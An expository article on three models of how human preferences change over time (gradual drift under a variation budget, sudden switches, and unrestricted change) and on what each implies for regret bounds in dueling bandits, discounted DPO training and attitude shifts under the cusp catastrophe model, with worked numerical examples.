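# Slow drift, sudden switches or adversarial change: three models of how human preferences change

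## Learning from choices when preferences can change

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. Film recommenders, search engines and chatbots all use it. The usual methods assume that a person's preferences stay the same while the system learns them, but they may change. Someone who liked short answers from a chatbot in January may want long ones by June.

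Researchers in online learning, the study of systems that must act while their data are still arriving, have three ways to drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. Preferences may drift by a limited total amount, hold steady and then jump, or change in any way at all. Each mathematical model is also a description of people, and what a designer can promise about a system depends on which description is accurate.

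### Options, rounds and comparisons

Suppose a system has K options, such as films, search results or drafts of a reply. In each round, it offers a person two of them and records only which one the person picks, not a score, a reason or how close the decision was. Each round is a comparison. Papers on the subject call the options arms, the comparison a duel and the whole problem dueling bandits. Such limited feedback has a practical advantage. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to give calibrated scores.

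The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, describe a chatbot that learns from users' choices. The user sends a prompt, the system generates several candidate replies and shows two, the user marks the better one, and the system updates its estimates and repeats the process. If the system always shows what currently looks best, it may never find a better option, but if it experiments all the time, it keeps showing people things they do not want, so it has to balance the two. The formal setting also allows the system to offer the same option twice in one round, which amounts to settling on that option. The user's pick then carries no information, so a system that has settled completely cannot detect that the user's preferences have changed.

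The choice probability Pₜ(i, j) is the probability that the person picks option i over option j in round t. Pₜ(j, i) equals 1 − Pₜ(i, j), and Pₜ(i, i) is set to ½. In the classical problem, the probabilities are the same in every round, so the subscript t can be dropped.

K options make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, too many to learn one by one when K is large, so designers usually assume a pattern. The dominant choice, according to Pukdee and colleagues, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option i a score r(i) and sets

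P(i, j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j))).

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a probability of 0.5, a lead of 0.62 gives the higher-scoring option 0.65, and a lead of 2 gives it 0.88. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when real choices don't follow the formula, the standard fitting method converges on the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the data. Those scores can describe a person poorly if their preferences change. Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time in half the data and 20% of the time in the other half. One fixed pair of scores fitted to all the data gives 50%, which implies the person was indifferent, although they had a clear preference in each half.

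The best option in round t, called the Condorcet winner, is the one the person would pick over each other option at least half the time. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) uses this definition. A Condorcet winner always exists when there are two options, but may not when there are three. In an example from the Stanford slides, three equal-sized groups of pizza eaters have rotating rankings, so pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats Hawaiian and Hawaiian beats pepperoni, each by two to one. Bradley–Terry scores rule out such cycles because they place all options in a single order. An alternative is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average choice probability. It always exists, but it can differ from an option that narrowly beats every rival.

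### Static and dynamic regret

Regret measures what a system's offers cost the person, compared with some reference. Let xₜ and yₜ be the two options on offer in round t. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, charge each round with the margin by which the person would favour a reference option over the two on offer, averaged over the two. Static regret adds these charges up against the single fixed option that makes the total largest:

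Static regret = maxᵢ Σₜ ½ · (Pₜ(i, xₜ) + Pₜ(i, yₜ) − 1).

Dynamic regret uses a reference that moves. With i*ₜ for the best option in round t,

Dynamic regret = Σₜ ½ · (Pₜ(i*ₜ, xₜ) + Pₜ(i*ₜ, yₜ) − 1).

Both sums run over all T rounds. With two options, they are equal when the best option never changes, but they can differ greatly when it does. With three or more, static regret can be larger even if the best option stays the same, because some other option may beat the ones on offer by a wider margin than the best option does. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) shows how the two sums can differ when there are two options and their order flips halfway. In a ten-round version with milder numbers, the person picks A over B with probability 0.8 in rounds 1 to 5 and 0.2 in rounds 6 to 10.

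If a system offers only A for ten rounds, its dynamic regret is zero in the first five, when A is the best option. From round 6 the best option is B, which the person would pick over A with probability 0.8, so the regret grows by ½ · (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.3 per round and totals 1.5 after round 10. The system's static regret is zero whether the fixed reference is A or B. Measured against A, it loses nothing because it offered A in every round. Measured against B, it gains 0.3 in each of the first five rounds and loses 0.3 in each of the last five.

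| What the system offers | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| A alone in all ten rounds | 0 | 1.5 |
| A and B together in all ten rounds | 0 | 1.5 |
| Both in rounds 1–2, A in 3–5, both in 6–7, B in 8–10 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| A in rounds 1–5, B in 6–10 | −1.5 | 0 |

A static regret of zero is therefore compatible with five rounds out of ten spent on the wrong option. The negative entries belong to systems that did better than any fixed choice could have done. The third row is the most instructive: that system pays 0.15 for each of the four rounds in which it compares, and in exchange it finds the new favourite. (Two comparisons would rarely be enough in practice. With these probabilities the person picks the favourite both times in only 64% of cases.)

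Averaging regret over the two options is a convention. The Stanford slides also define strong regret, which counts only the worse option, and weak regret, which counts only the better one. The system in the second row has zero weak regret, since the person's favourite is always one of the two options.

### What counts as a change of preference

These definitions treat every change in the choice probability alike, but a person may start picking B for reasons that have little to do with a change in what they want.

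One reason preferences change is that people learn new information. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli describe someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until learning that the left one has won. This changes only a derived preference, one that follows from a more basic wish together with a belief. The basic wish for a winning ticket, which they call fundamental, stays the same. Information can also change fundamental preferences. In another of their examples, a sociable person receives a letter with news of a death and loses the taste for company. Strohmaier and Messerli count this as fundamental change because no deeper wish combines with the news to justify avoiding parties.

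Preferences can also depend on the situation. Jacobs (2016) remarks in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that it is no surprise if a consumer trades off ice cream against winter boots differently in January and July. Similarly, someone who leaves the last biscuit on the plate may take one when there are plenty.

Habitual carelessness also changes the choice probability, although a single slip does not. A person who picks A 80% of the time when attentive, but clicks at random in half of all rounds, picks A 65% of the time overall. Random clicking can only move the probability towards one half, so it cannot make B the best option.

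For economists, the boundary between changed tastes and changed circumstances is, in Jacobs's phrase, "a matter of definition". When behaviour changes, an economist can write down a new utility function, the numerical summary of what someone wants, or look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to the old function as an input, so that the function itself stays constant. If nothing suitable turns up, the economist can still posit a cause that nobody can observe.

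In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) took that second approach to an extreme. They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to look for hidden changes in prices and incomes instead. On their account, a person who hears good music and then wants more of it has the same tastes as before. Listening has built up skill, so each hour of listening produces more appreciation, which lowers the effective price of appreciation. With heroin, each use instead makes future euphoria costlier to produce, and if the user's demand for euphoria responds little to its cost, the doses grow. Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness.

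There are good objections to the stable-taste account. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that heroin acts on the nervous system, which is where preferences reside if they are mental states, so it would be odd if heroin left every fundamental preference intact. They also doubt that the account is simpler once its extra assumptions are counted. Jacobs cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who sees little difference between saying that listening changes music's power to relax and saying that it changes the taste for music. Data alone will not settle the argument, because an observer can attribute inconsistent choices to either unstable or irrational preferences. Jacobs notes that any test of stability assumes rationality, and vice versa.

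A learning system doesn't need to settle most of this dispute, because an option that the person has stopped picking is a bad offer whatever the cause. But the designer has to decide how much of the situation to record. Saha and Gupta motivate their work with viewers whose preferred videos depend on the time of day, and Kleine Buening and Saha with films that suit a season. If a system records the hour, it can keep separate probabilities for morning and evening, so a preference that seemed to flip twice a day becomes two constant ones. The three models describe the changes that remain when a person chooses between the same options in the same recorded situation. The cause still affects whether such a change is sudden or gradual, since a letter can change someone's choices at once, while an ear for music takes years to develop.

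### Three models of change, and the possibility of none

The slow-drift model allows choice probabilities to change in every round, as long as the total change stays small relative to the number of rounds (the limit on this total is the variation budget, V). It suits preference changes whose causes build up over time. Under this model, recent answers are a nearly accurate guide to current preferences, and a system can gradually discount older ones. *PREFER* (2026), a paper on personalised review summaries, simulates this kind of drift with a user whose interest shifts linearly from one aspect of the reviews to another. The system's estimates lagged behind the shift, and one of the two versions tested recovered only weakly.

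Under the switching model, preferences are constant except at a limited number of jumps, S. Old answers are as useful as new ones until a jump makes them misleading, and the learner must then notice quickly and start afresh. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated preference reversals on a benchmark of 1,500 people and 21 language models. Models that did not keep learning after deployment scored 0.480, below the 0.537 of random selection. *PEARL* also argues that real shifts are usually partial. For example, a user who switches from wanting concise answers to detailed ones still wants the facts to be right.

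The adversarial model places no restriction on how preferences change. A guarantee under this model must hold for every sequence of preferences, including the one a hostile opponent would choose to make the system fail, though the model does not assume that such an opponent exists. Saha and Gupta set up their problem this way before adding limits on the amount of change. The model cannot be wrong as a description of people, because it allows every possible path, including those that drift or switch. However, a guarantee that covers every path may be too weak to be useful.

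It is also possible that nothing has changed. If a person picks A over B with a constant probability of 0.65, the chance of five B picks in a row is about 0.5%. Over 10,000 rounds such runs occur dozens of times, and each may look like a change in preference. Some psychologists hold that people construct many preferences on the spot, by methods that vary with the context, in which case answers may scatter without any trend. The economist Charles Plott's "discovered preference hypothesis" holds that people have stable preferences but need experience to find out what they are, so their early answers scatter more than later ones. Jacobs notes that no experiment can refute this hypothesis unless its defenders specify how much experience is enough. A system that mistakes scatter for change discards good data and collects comparisons it doesn't need.

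### A running example

We can compare the models using an imaginary person whose choices the system observes for 10,000 rounds. This person picks A over B with probability 0.65 at the start and 0.35 at the end. In Bradley–Terry terms, A's score starts 0.62 above B's and ends 0.62 below it.

The probability can change from 0.65 to 0.35 in different ways. It may fall steadily by 0.00003 a round, crossing one half in the middle. It may stay at 0.65 for 5,000 rounds and then drop to 0.35 in a single step. Or it may move up and down in a pattern that fits neither description. The total movement is 0.30 for both the steady fall and the single drop, but they lead to different regret if the system doesn't adapt. A system that offers only A for all 10,000 rounds has a dynamic regret of about 375 with the steady fall and 750 with the single drop, because every round after the drop carries the full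 loss of 0.15.

The system receives only a list of picks, not these paths. In the first 1,000 comparisons, a person who stays at 0.65 picks A about 650 times, and a person on the slide picks it about 635 times. Chance alone moves either count by about 15.

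## The case for slow drift

Most things that change a person's tastes, such as ageing, forming habits and hearing new songs, do so a little at a time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists growing experience, new contexts and changing goals as reasons one person's judgements shift. If a choice depends on hundreds of small influences, any one of them can rarely change the choice probability much, and their combined effect changes gradually. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also describe real preference drift as typically gradual, but they use this as a premise for a simulation. Long-run studies of values and attitudes, covered in a later section, are a better test.

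The case for slow drift is even stronger for systems that pool answers from many people. Suppose 10,000 users each change their minds overnight, but on different nights spread over a year. The share of users who pick A over B then changes gradually, although no single user drifted. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists demographic change and cultural trends among the causes of shifting preference data, and both usually change pooled preferences gradually.

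When the person in the running example slides from 0.65 to 0.35 over 10,000 rounds, an answer 1,000 rounds old reflects a probability only 0.03 away from the current one. An answer 5,000 rounds old is off by 0.15, as much as A's initial lead over an even split. Evidence steadily loses value as it ages, so the designer has to decide how much of it to keep.

### The variation budget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, gave "slow" a precise meaning. In their setting, the system offers one option per round and receives a reward between 0 and 1, such as a rating. Let μₜ(k) be the average reward of option k in round t. The variation budget V is an upper limit on the total movement of these averages:

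Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V,

where the sum runs from round 1 to round T − 1. Saha and Gupta adapted the definition to comparisons by using choice probabilities in place of average rewards:

Σₜ maxᵢ,ⱼ |Pₜ(i, j) − Pₜ₋₁(i, j)| ≤ V,

with the sum running from round 2 to round T. Only the largest change in each round counts. If the probability of picking A over B changes by 0.01 and that of picking A over C changes by 0.03, the round adds 0.03. Movements in opposite directions do not cancel out, so a person who slides from 0.65 to 0.35 and back uses up 0.60 despite ending where they began.

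V limits the total amount of change but not how suddenly it happens. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two reward paths that both use a budget of 3, one over the whole period and the other within the first third. They allow rewards to change "continuously, in discrete shocks" or at a varying rate. In the running example, the steady fall and the single drop both have V = 0.30. A guarantee that depends only on V therefore covers jumps as well as drift.

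### How much of the past to keep

Suppose a system judges the options using only a window of the last w rounds. A short window makes its estimates noisy, and a long one makes them stale. Besbes and colleagues describe this as a tension between remembering and forgetting.

The loss from noise depends on how many observations each option gets. If the system spreads w rounds over K options, each gets about w/K. The average of n noisy answers is typically off by about 1/√n, so these estimates are off by about √(K/w). The system cannot reliably distinguish options whose values differ by less than that, so it can lose about that much in every round. Over T rounds, noise adds about T√(K/w) to the total loss.

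To bound the loss from staleness, we divide the T rounds into blocks of w rounds. If preferences move by a total of v within a block, the option that is best over the whole block never trails the current best option by more than 2v. Each option can move by at most v, so a larger gap could not close within the block, and the other option would have been best over the block instead. The loss in each block is therefore at most 2wv. The movements in all the blocks add up to at most V, so the total loss from staleness is at most 2wV, or about wV if we ignore the constant.

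The total is roughly

T√(K/w) + wV.

The two terms are equal when w = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), and each then equals (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). In the running example, with K = 2, V = 0.30 and T = 10,000, the window is about 1,300 rounds and the regret is on the order of 390.

| Window w | Cost of noise | Cost of staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,414 | 30 | 1,444 |
| 500 | 632 | 150 | 782 |
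| 1,300 | 392 | 390 | 782 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 3,000 | 3,141 |

The total barely changes for windows between 500 and 1,300 rounds (its minimum is about 740, at a window of about 820), so the designer need not choose the window precisely. These figures are rough upper limits, not forecasts. With the constant from Besbes and colleagues' proof, the limit for this example would be about 3,600, even though a system that always offered the worse option could lose at most 1,500. The result is mainly useful for showing how regret grows over long periods.

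Besbes and colleagues proved that a simple policy, Rexp3, achieves this rate up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. Rexp3 runs a standard algorithm, Exp3, which picks options at random but gives more weight to those that have earned higher rewards. At the end of each block, Rexp3 restarts Exp3 from scratch.

They also proved that no policy can achieve a lower order of regret. Their worst case for slow change consists entirely of small jumps between blocks of w rounds. In each block, one randomly chosen option has an average reward about 1/√w higher than the rest, which is too small a difference for any policy to identify that option reliably before the block ends. Nothing the policy learns in one block helps in the next, so it loses about √w per block and T/√w overall. The budget limits how short the blocks can be, and the shortest permitted blocks give the T^(2/3) rate.

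Saha and Gupta obtained the same rate for comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound for three or more options. Their algorithm, DEX3.S, runs two copies of Exp3 against each other. Each copy proposes one option, and the copy whose option the person picks gets the reward. The algorithm also gives every option a tiny share of the weight in each round, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover if tastes shift towards it. In simulations with ten options and a budget of 10, regret grew at about the predicted rate. An older algorithm, REX3, did almost as well, although it has no guarantee against a moving best option. The simulated drift was probably much milder than the worst case.

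Restarting is a crude way to forget because the system knows least just after each restart. A sliding window drops the oldest answer whenever a new one arrives. Discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each round that passes. The weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9992 gives a memory of roughly 1,300 rounds, and an answer loses half its weight after about 900. Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that all three methods achieve the best possible order of regret under a variation budget.

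### When the budget is unknown or keeps growing

Rexp3 must be given V in advance, but designers rarely know it. Besbes and colleagues calculated that if the designer assumes V is constant when it grows in proportion to T^(1/4), regret is of order T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) for the correct setting. Over 10,000 rounds, that is nearly five times as much regret. They suggest estimating V from past data, which requires the system to have made some of its choices at random.

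How V grows also determines whether a system improves with experience. If V stays at 0.30, the average regret per round falls from about 0.039 over 10,000 rounds to 0.008 over a million, ignoring constants. But if the person keeps drifting back and forth at 0.00003 a round, V and total regret both grow in proportion to T, and the average stays near 0.039 however long the system learns. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reject endless drift at a constant rate as unrealistic because they expect preferences to stabilise after a transition, and steady improvement depends on their being right. Besbes and colleagues note that when V is below about 1/√T, the problem is no harder than one with fixed preferences. For 10,000 rounds, that means a total movement below about 0.01.

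### Smooth change

If tastes change through ageing and habit, they should not jump, and a model that allows jumps may be too pessimistic. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Jia, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a learner gains when it can rule out jumps.

They rescale time to run from 0 to 1 and require each option's average reward to follow a smooth curve. A number β sets the degree of smoothness, and a curve that meets the condition is called β-Hölder. For a whole number β, the curve must have β − 1 derivatives, and both the curve and the last of those derivatives may change only at a limited rate. When β = 1, the condition limits how fast rewards change. When β = 2, it also limits how fast that rate changes, so the curve cannot have a sharp corner.

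In the running example, the steady fall in choice probability has a constant slope of −0.3 in rescaled time, so it meets the condition for every β. The single drop of 0.30 takes one ten-thousandth of the period, giving a slope of −3,000. A third person, who moves steadily towards B until the halfway point and then back at the same speed, satisfies β = 1 but not β = 2, because the direction reverses in a single round.

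Jia and colleagues found that ruling out jumps makes no difference to the order of regret. For β = 1 the best achievable rate is still T^(2/3), because a worst-case path can do as much harm with sharp corners as with jumps. Ruling out sharp corners does help, and for β = 2 the rate falls to T^(3/5). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 460 and T^(3/5) about 250. Their policy for β = 2 still restarts at regular intervals and never estimates the direction of the drift. They also proved that for any whole number β, regret in the worst case is at least of order

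T^((β+1)/(2β+1)).

An extension of the window argument explains this exponent. A learner does worst when an option's lead keeps appearing and vanishing before the learner can confirm it. On a smooth path, a lead that lasts w rounds and then vanishes can reach a height of only about λ(w/T)^β, where the coefficient λ sets how sharply the path may bend. The learner misses the lead if its height is below the noise, √(K/w). Setting the two equal gives the longest lead that it can miss. A loss of √(K/w) in each of T rounds then comes to

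T^((β+1)/(2β+1)) · λ^(1/(2β+1)) · K^(β/(2β+1)).

Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved that this is the best possible rate for every positive β, as long as the changes are large enough to matter. As β increases, the exponent approaches ½, the rate for fixed preferences, so very smooth drift is almost as easy to learn from as no drift. Suk also showed that an existing algorithm, META, achieves the rate up to logarithmic factors without being given β or λ, whereas Jia and colleagues' policy needs the smoothness in advance. META re-tests discarded options at random times and restarts when it detects that no option has stayed good enough to keep choosing.

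Suk requires only that the gaps between each option and the best one change smoothly. If a good mood raises someone's ratings of all films equally, the gaps stay the same, even when the mood changes erratically.

These theorems are an imperfect guide to human preferences. They apply to systems that receive a reward for one option at a time, and neither Suk nor Jia and colleagues extended them to comparisons between options. Suk also points out that a sufficiently smooth curve can pass through any finite series of rewards, even one with jumps. The guarantee is informative only if λ is small and β moderate, because a very wiggly curve has a large λ and the proven limit grows with β. A designer who relies on smoothness is therefore assuming that tastes change gradually, which no theorem can establish.

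### Discounting old answers when training a language model

Son and colleagues applied discounting to the training of chatbots. Developers often train a language model on people's comparisons between replies, collected over months or years. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the replies that people chose and lowers that of those they rejected. It treats all comparisons alike, so if preferences have changed, the old comparisons act as wrong labels.

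For comparison i, let hᵢ measure how far training has moved the model towards the chosen reply:

hᵢ = τ · [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))].

Here π is the probability that the model gives a reply, π₀ is the probability before this training, and τ is a constant that sets the scale. In the Bradley–Terry formula, hᵢ takes the place of the difference between two scores. Son and colleagues' method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

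−Σᵢ γ^(aᵢ) · log(1 / (1 + e^(−hᵢ))),

where aᵢ is the age of the comparison in time steps. Ordinary DPO is the case γ = 1. With γ = 0.95, the value in several of their tests, a comparison loses half its weight after about 14 steps and retains 8% of it after 50.

Their theory sets the discount from a variation budget B, which limits the total movement of the d numbers that describe the true preferences:

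γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)),

where T is the number of time steps. Faster drift calls for quicker forgetting. With this setting, the finished model's shortfall in expected reward, compared with the best model for current preferences, is at most of order d · √B · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this limit takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed. The proof assumes a simplified type of model, a known B and some data from every time step.

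Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 100 time steps and 20 comparisons in each. The true preferences stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33 and then stayed constant again. Ordinary DPO was the least accurate at predicting current preferences. Discounting achieved more than 80% accuracy for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, including the value of about 0.94 that their formula gives for this path. A sliding window eventually did about as well but needed more training steps, and its results depended more on its length. The best window was 33 time steps, just short of the 34 in the final constant stretch. A longer window included contradictory answers, while a window of 10 time steps slowed training.

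They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 on three altered datasets. One used survey answers from different countries about global issues. The simulated preferences shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. With discounting, the model predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% with methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt did not noticeably improve ordinary DPO.

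To test sudden change, Son and colleagues labelled one dataset with two automated scoring models, switching from one to the other at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. They also varied how many of the comparisons had a different answer after the switch. When no more than 70% of the answers changed, discounting and ordinary DPO were about equally accurate. When nearly all of them changed and the switch was recent, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and discounting was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. In a test with no switch, discounting matched ordinary DPO's accuracy.

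The last dataset moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually. In the gradual version, discounting beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points. The published formula for this transition appears to have its two blending weights swapped. Taken literally, it describes a jump to safety, a slow return to helpfulness and a second jump to safety. If the experiment followed that formula, it did not test gradual change.

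In the sudden version, Son and colleagues set the discount from the known date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − date of change).

For a change at step 80, this gives γ ≈ 0.77, so every answer from before the change has a weight of less than 1%. A deployed system would not know when the change happens, so this result shows how well discounting can work when that is already known. The tests with a fixed γ of 0.95 are better evidence of how discounting would work in practice.

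These experiments all simulated drift, using differences between countries in place of changes over time and scoring models in place of people who had changed their minds. They show that discounting works when preferences shift, but they are not evidence that people's preferences shift this way.

As a safeguard, developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, and DPO has such a penalty built in. *Controllable AI* (2026) explains that this does not remove the need for discounting, because the penalty limits how much the model changes but does not update stale preference data.

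### Other tests of gradual drift

In a simulation by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, the preferences of 75% of users reversed over three periods, then stayed fixed for seven more. Every method lost reward during the transition. Their method, PEARL, tried more alternatives during those periods and overtook a greedy method in the fourth. By the tenth, its average reward was 0.641, 3.6 points higher than the greedy method's. Trying alternatives can look wasteful while preferences are changing but increase reward once preferences settle.

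*PREFER*, the work on personalised review summaries, guarantees a regret limit based on a budget for the user's interests. The limit grows as the budget times √T, plus a term for a restriction on the estimates. For a fixed budget, √T grows more slowly than T^(2/3), but the two limits measure different things. The limit in *PREFER* applies to a substitute loss that the system calculates from feedback on the summaries it showed. It does not guarantee that the estimates stay close to the user's real interests.

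The simulated interests in *PREFER* moved in a straight line between two constant stretches, as did the preferences simulated by Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy and the survey opinions simulated by Son and colleagues. Such paths have a sharp corner at each end of the slope, so they meet the condition for β = 1 but not for β = 2. Two corners would make learning only slightly harder, since a learner could treat each stretch as a separate smooth problem. Still, none of these simulations included the smooth curves that ageing or habit might produce.

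Forgetting also matters within a single long conversation. In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) gives the example of a user who says they love spicy food and, ten turns later, mentions a stomach ache. A chatbot that overweights the first statement may recommend a curry. Liao's method reduces a model's attention to earlier turns as they age, but exempts the developer's standing instructions. In the basic version, a statement from ten turns ago keeps a little over half its original weight relative to the current turn. A second version forgets faster when the user's latest message closely resembles an earlier one, on the theory that people often reuse much of their wording when correcting themselves.

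Liao tested both versions on conversations that spanned several sessions, with another language model as the judge. The judge preferred the basic version's replies to the unmodified model's in 54.9% of cases, and the faster-forgetting version's in 59.0%. For ordinary DPO the figure was 44.6%, and the trained model also became much worse at predicting normal text. On a general instruction dataset, where earlier turns usually remain relevant, the faster-forgetting version of a larger model won only 49.2% of the time.

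Similar wording is an imperfect sign of contradiction. Liao acknowledges that a user who adds a detail to an earlier preference may trigger the same forgetting as one who withdraws it. The stomach ache is also a difficult case, because it changes the user's situation but may not change their taste for spicy food. They will probably want curry again next week, and by then the system may have discounted their only statement of that taste.

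## The case for sudden switches

People can hold a preference for years and lose it in a day. Someone who gets food poisoning from oysters may never order them again, and a smoker may throw away a half-full packet and not buy another. On this view, people keep a preference until an event, a decision or a build-up of pressure overturns it.

After a switch, an answer's usefulness depends on whether it came before or after the switch, not on its age. When the choice probability of the person in the running example drops from 0.65 to 0.35 after round 5,000, an answer from round 4,999 is as misleading as one from round 1. Discounting handles this badly because it throws away good evidence before the drop and keeps relying on bad evidence afterwards. With a memory of 1,300 rounds, a system's estimate of the choice probability would stay above one half for about 900 rounds after the drop.

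### Counting switches

Saha and Gupta measure this kind of change by S, the number of rounds in which any choice probability differs from the round before. S ignores the size of a change. The single drop has S = 1 and the steady fall has S = 9,999, although both have a variation budget of 0.30. S also includes changes that leave the best option in place, such as a shift between two options that the person rarely picks. (A later section covers significant shifts, a count that leaves out harmless changes.)

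S switches divide the T rounds into S + 1 constant stretches. Preferences are fixed within each stretch, so the only loss comes from noise. By the same reasoning as for the window, a learner can lose about √(K/n) per round in a stretch of n rounds, or √(Kn) in total. The sum over all stretches is greatest when they are equally long, with n = T/(S + 1), and it then comes to

(S + 1) · √(KT/(S + 1)) = √((S + 1)KT).

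Papers usually shorten this to √(SKT), sometimes by letting S stand for the number of stretches. For the single drop, the formula gives √(2 · 2 · 10,000) = 200, compared with 141 if preferences never changed and about 390 from the slow-drift formula. These are again rough orders of magnitude. For the steady fall, the formula gives about 14,100, but a system that always offered the worse option would lose only 750, so a guarantee based on S is worthless for someone whose preferences change slightly in every round.

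Saha and Gupta proved that no algorithm can improve on the √(SKT) rate when there are three or more options. In their worst case, as in Besbes and colleagues' worst case for slow change, each stretch has a new, randomly chosen best option. Saha and Gupta add a decoy that loses only to the best option and does just as well as the best option against all the others, so only a direct comparison can tell the two apart.

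### Detecting a switch and restarting

One way to cope with a switch is to detect it, discard the old answers and learn again. Suppose the system usually offers A alone but compares A with B at regular intervals, and counts how often the person picked A in the last 100 comparisons. While the probability of choosing A stays at 0.65, the count is around 65, and the chance that it is 45 or lower is about 1 in 30,000. The system can therefore treat a count that low as a sign of a switch. If the probability drops to 0.35, the expected count falls by 0.3 each time and reaches 45 after about 67 comparisons.

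Frequent comparisons reveal the switch sooner, but the system loses 0.075 on each one because one of the two options is second best. If comparisons are rare, the system keeps offering only A for longer after the drop and loses 0.15 per round.

| The system compares A and B in | Cost of comparisons | Cost of late detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| every round | 750 | 0 | 750 |
| every 3rd round | 250 | 20 | 270 |
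| every 10th round | 75 | 90 | 165 |
| every 30th round | 25 | 291 | 316 |

These totals leave out the losses from learning which option is better, at the start and again after the restart. The designer must also decide how readily the system should restart. A threshold of 50 picks instead of 45 would cut the wait to about 50 comparisons, but a person who hadn't changed would reach it in about 1 in 700 sets of 100, so a system that ran for a long time would often restart for no reason.

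Smaller switches are harder to detect. A drop one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many comparisons to detect, though it also does only a tenth as much harm per round. Detection also takes more comparisons when there are more options, because any discarded option could become the new favourite and the system has to keep checking them all.

### Keeping every option in play

Saha and Gupta's algorithm, DEX3.S, copes with switches without trying to detect them. Each of its two competing copies gives every option k a weight W(k) and usually proposes options in proportion to their weights. After the person's pick, the copy updates each weight:

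new W(k) = W(k) · e^(η · g(k)) + e · α · Σⱼ W(j).

Here g(k) is an estimate of option k's reward from the latest pick, η controls how fast the copy learns, and α is 1/T. The first term is the ordinary Exp3 update, and the second is the small share of the total weight that lets an option recover after a long run of poor results.

Because of the second term, no option's share falls below about 1/T, or 1 in 10,000 in the running example. Weights grow by multiplication, so even an option with a share that small can catch up fairly quickly once it starts to win. Each copy also proposes a random option, regardless of its weights, in a small fraction of rounds (4% with the recommended settings for the running example), so it keeps testing unpopular options.

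DEX3.S achieves the √(SKT) rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the designer knows S in advance. Otherwise the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), a regret bound about three times as large for a person with ten constant stretches. Saha and Gupta also ran simulations with ten options and about ten stretches. Regret grew roughly in proportion to √T, as predicted, but over long periods DEX3.S did only slightly better than a version without the extra share of weight. The simulated jumps had a standard deviation of just 0.05, so there may have been little to gain from forgetting.

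### How slow pressure can cause a sudden switch

The argument for slow drift assumes that gradual causes have gradual effects. Catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became popular in the 1970s, describes systems in which gradual causes can have sudden effects. *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R*, by Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers, explains the theory's most widely used model, the cusp, which psychologists have applied to attitudes.

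Let x be a person's attitude to something, with negative values for opposition and positive values for support. The number a represents outside pressure towards support, and b determines whether the person can settle on either side. The attitude moves until it reaches a resting point, where

x³ − bx − a = 0.

We can picture the attitude as a ball rolling downhill on a landscape of height x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax. If b is negative, the landscape has one valley, and the ball follows it as the pressure changes. If b is positive and the pressure is weak, there are two valleys with a ridge between them. The exact condition for two valleys is 27a² < 4b³. (The formula printed by Grasman and colleagues omits the square on a.)

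Suppose b = 1 and an opponent comes under slowly rising pressure, which later eases again.

| Pressure a | Attitude as a rises (b = 1) | Attitude as a falls again (b = 1) | Attitude if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −1.19 | −1.19 | −0.42 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 | 0.34 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.42 |

When a rises past 0.385, the valley on the left disappears and the attitude jumps from −0.58 to 1.15. If the pressure then eases below 0.385, the ball stays in the valley on the right, so the person remains a supporter until a falls to −0.385. With b = −1, the same changes in pressure move the attitude smoothly in both directions.

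In this model, two people under the same pressure can hold opposite attitudes because their histories differ, so a learning system cannot predict their choices from their current circumstances alone. Removing the cause of a switch also may not restore the old preference.

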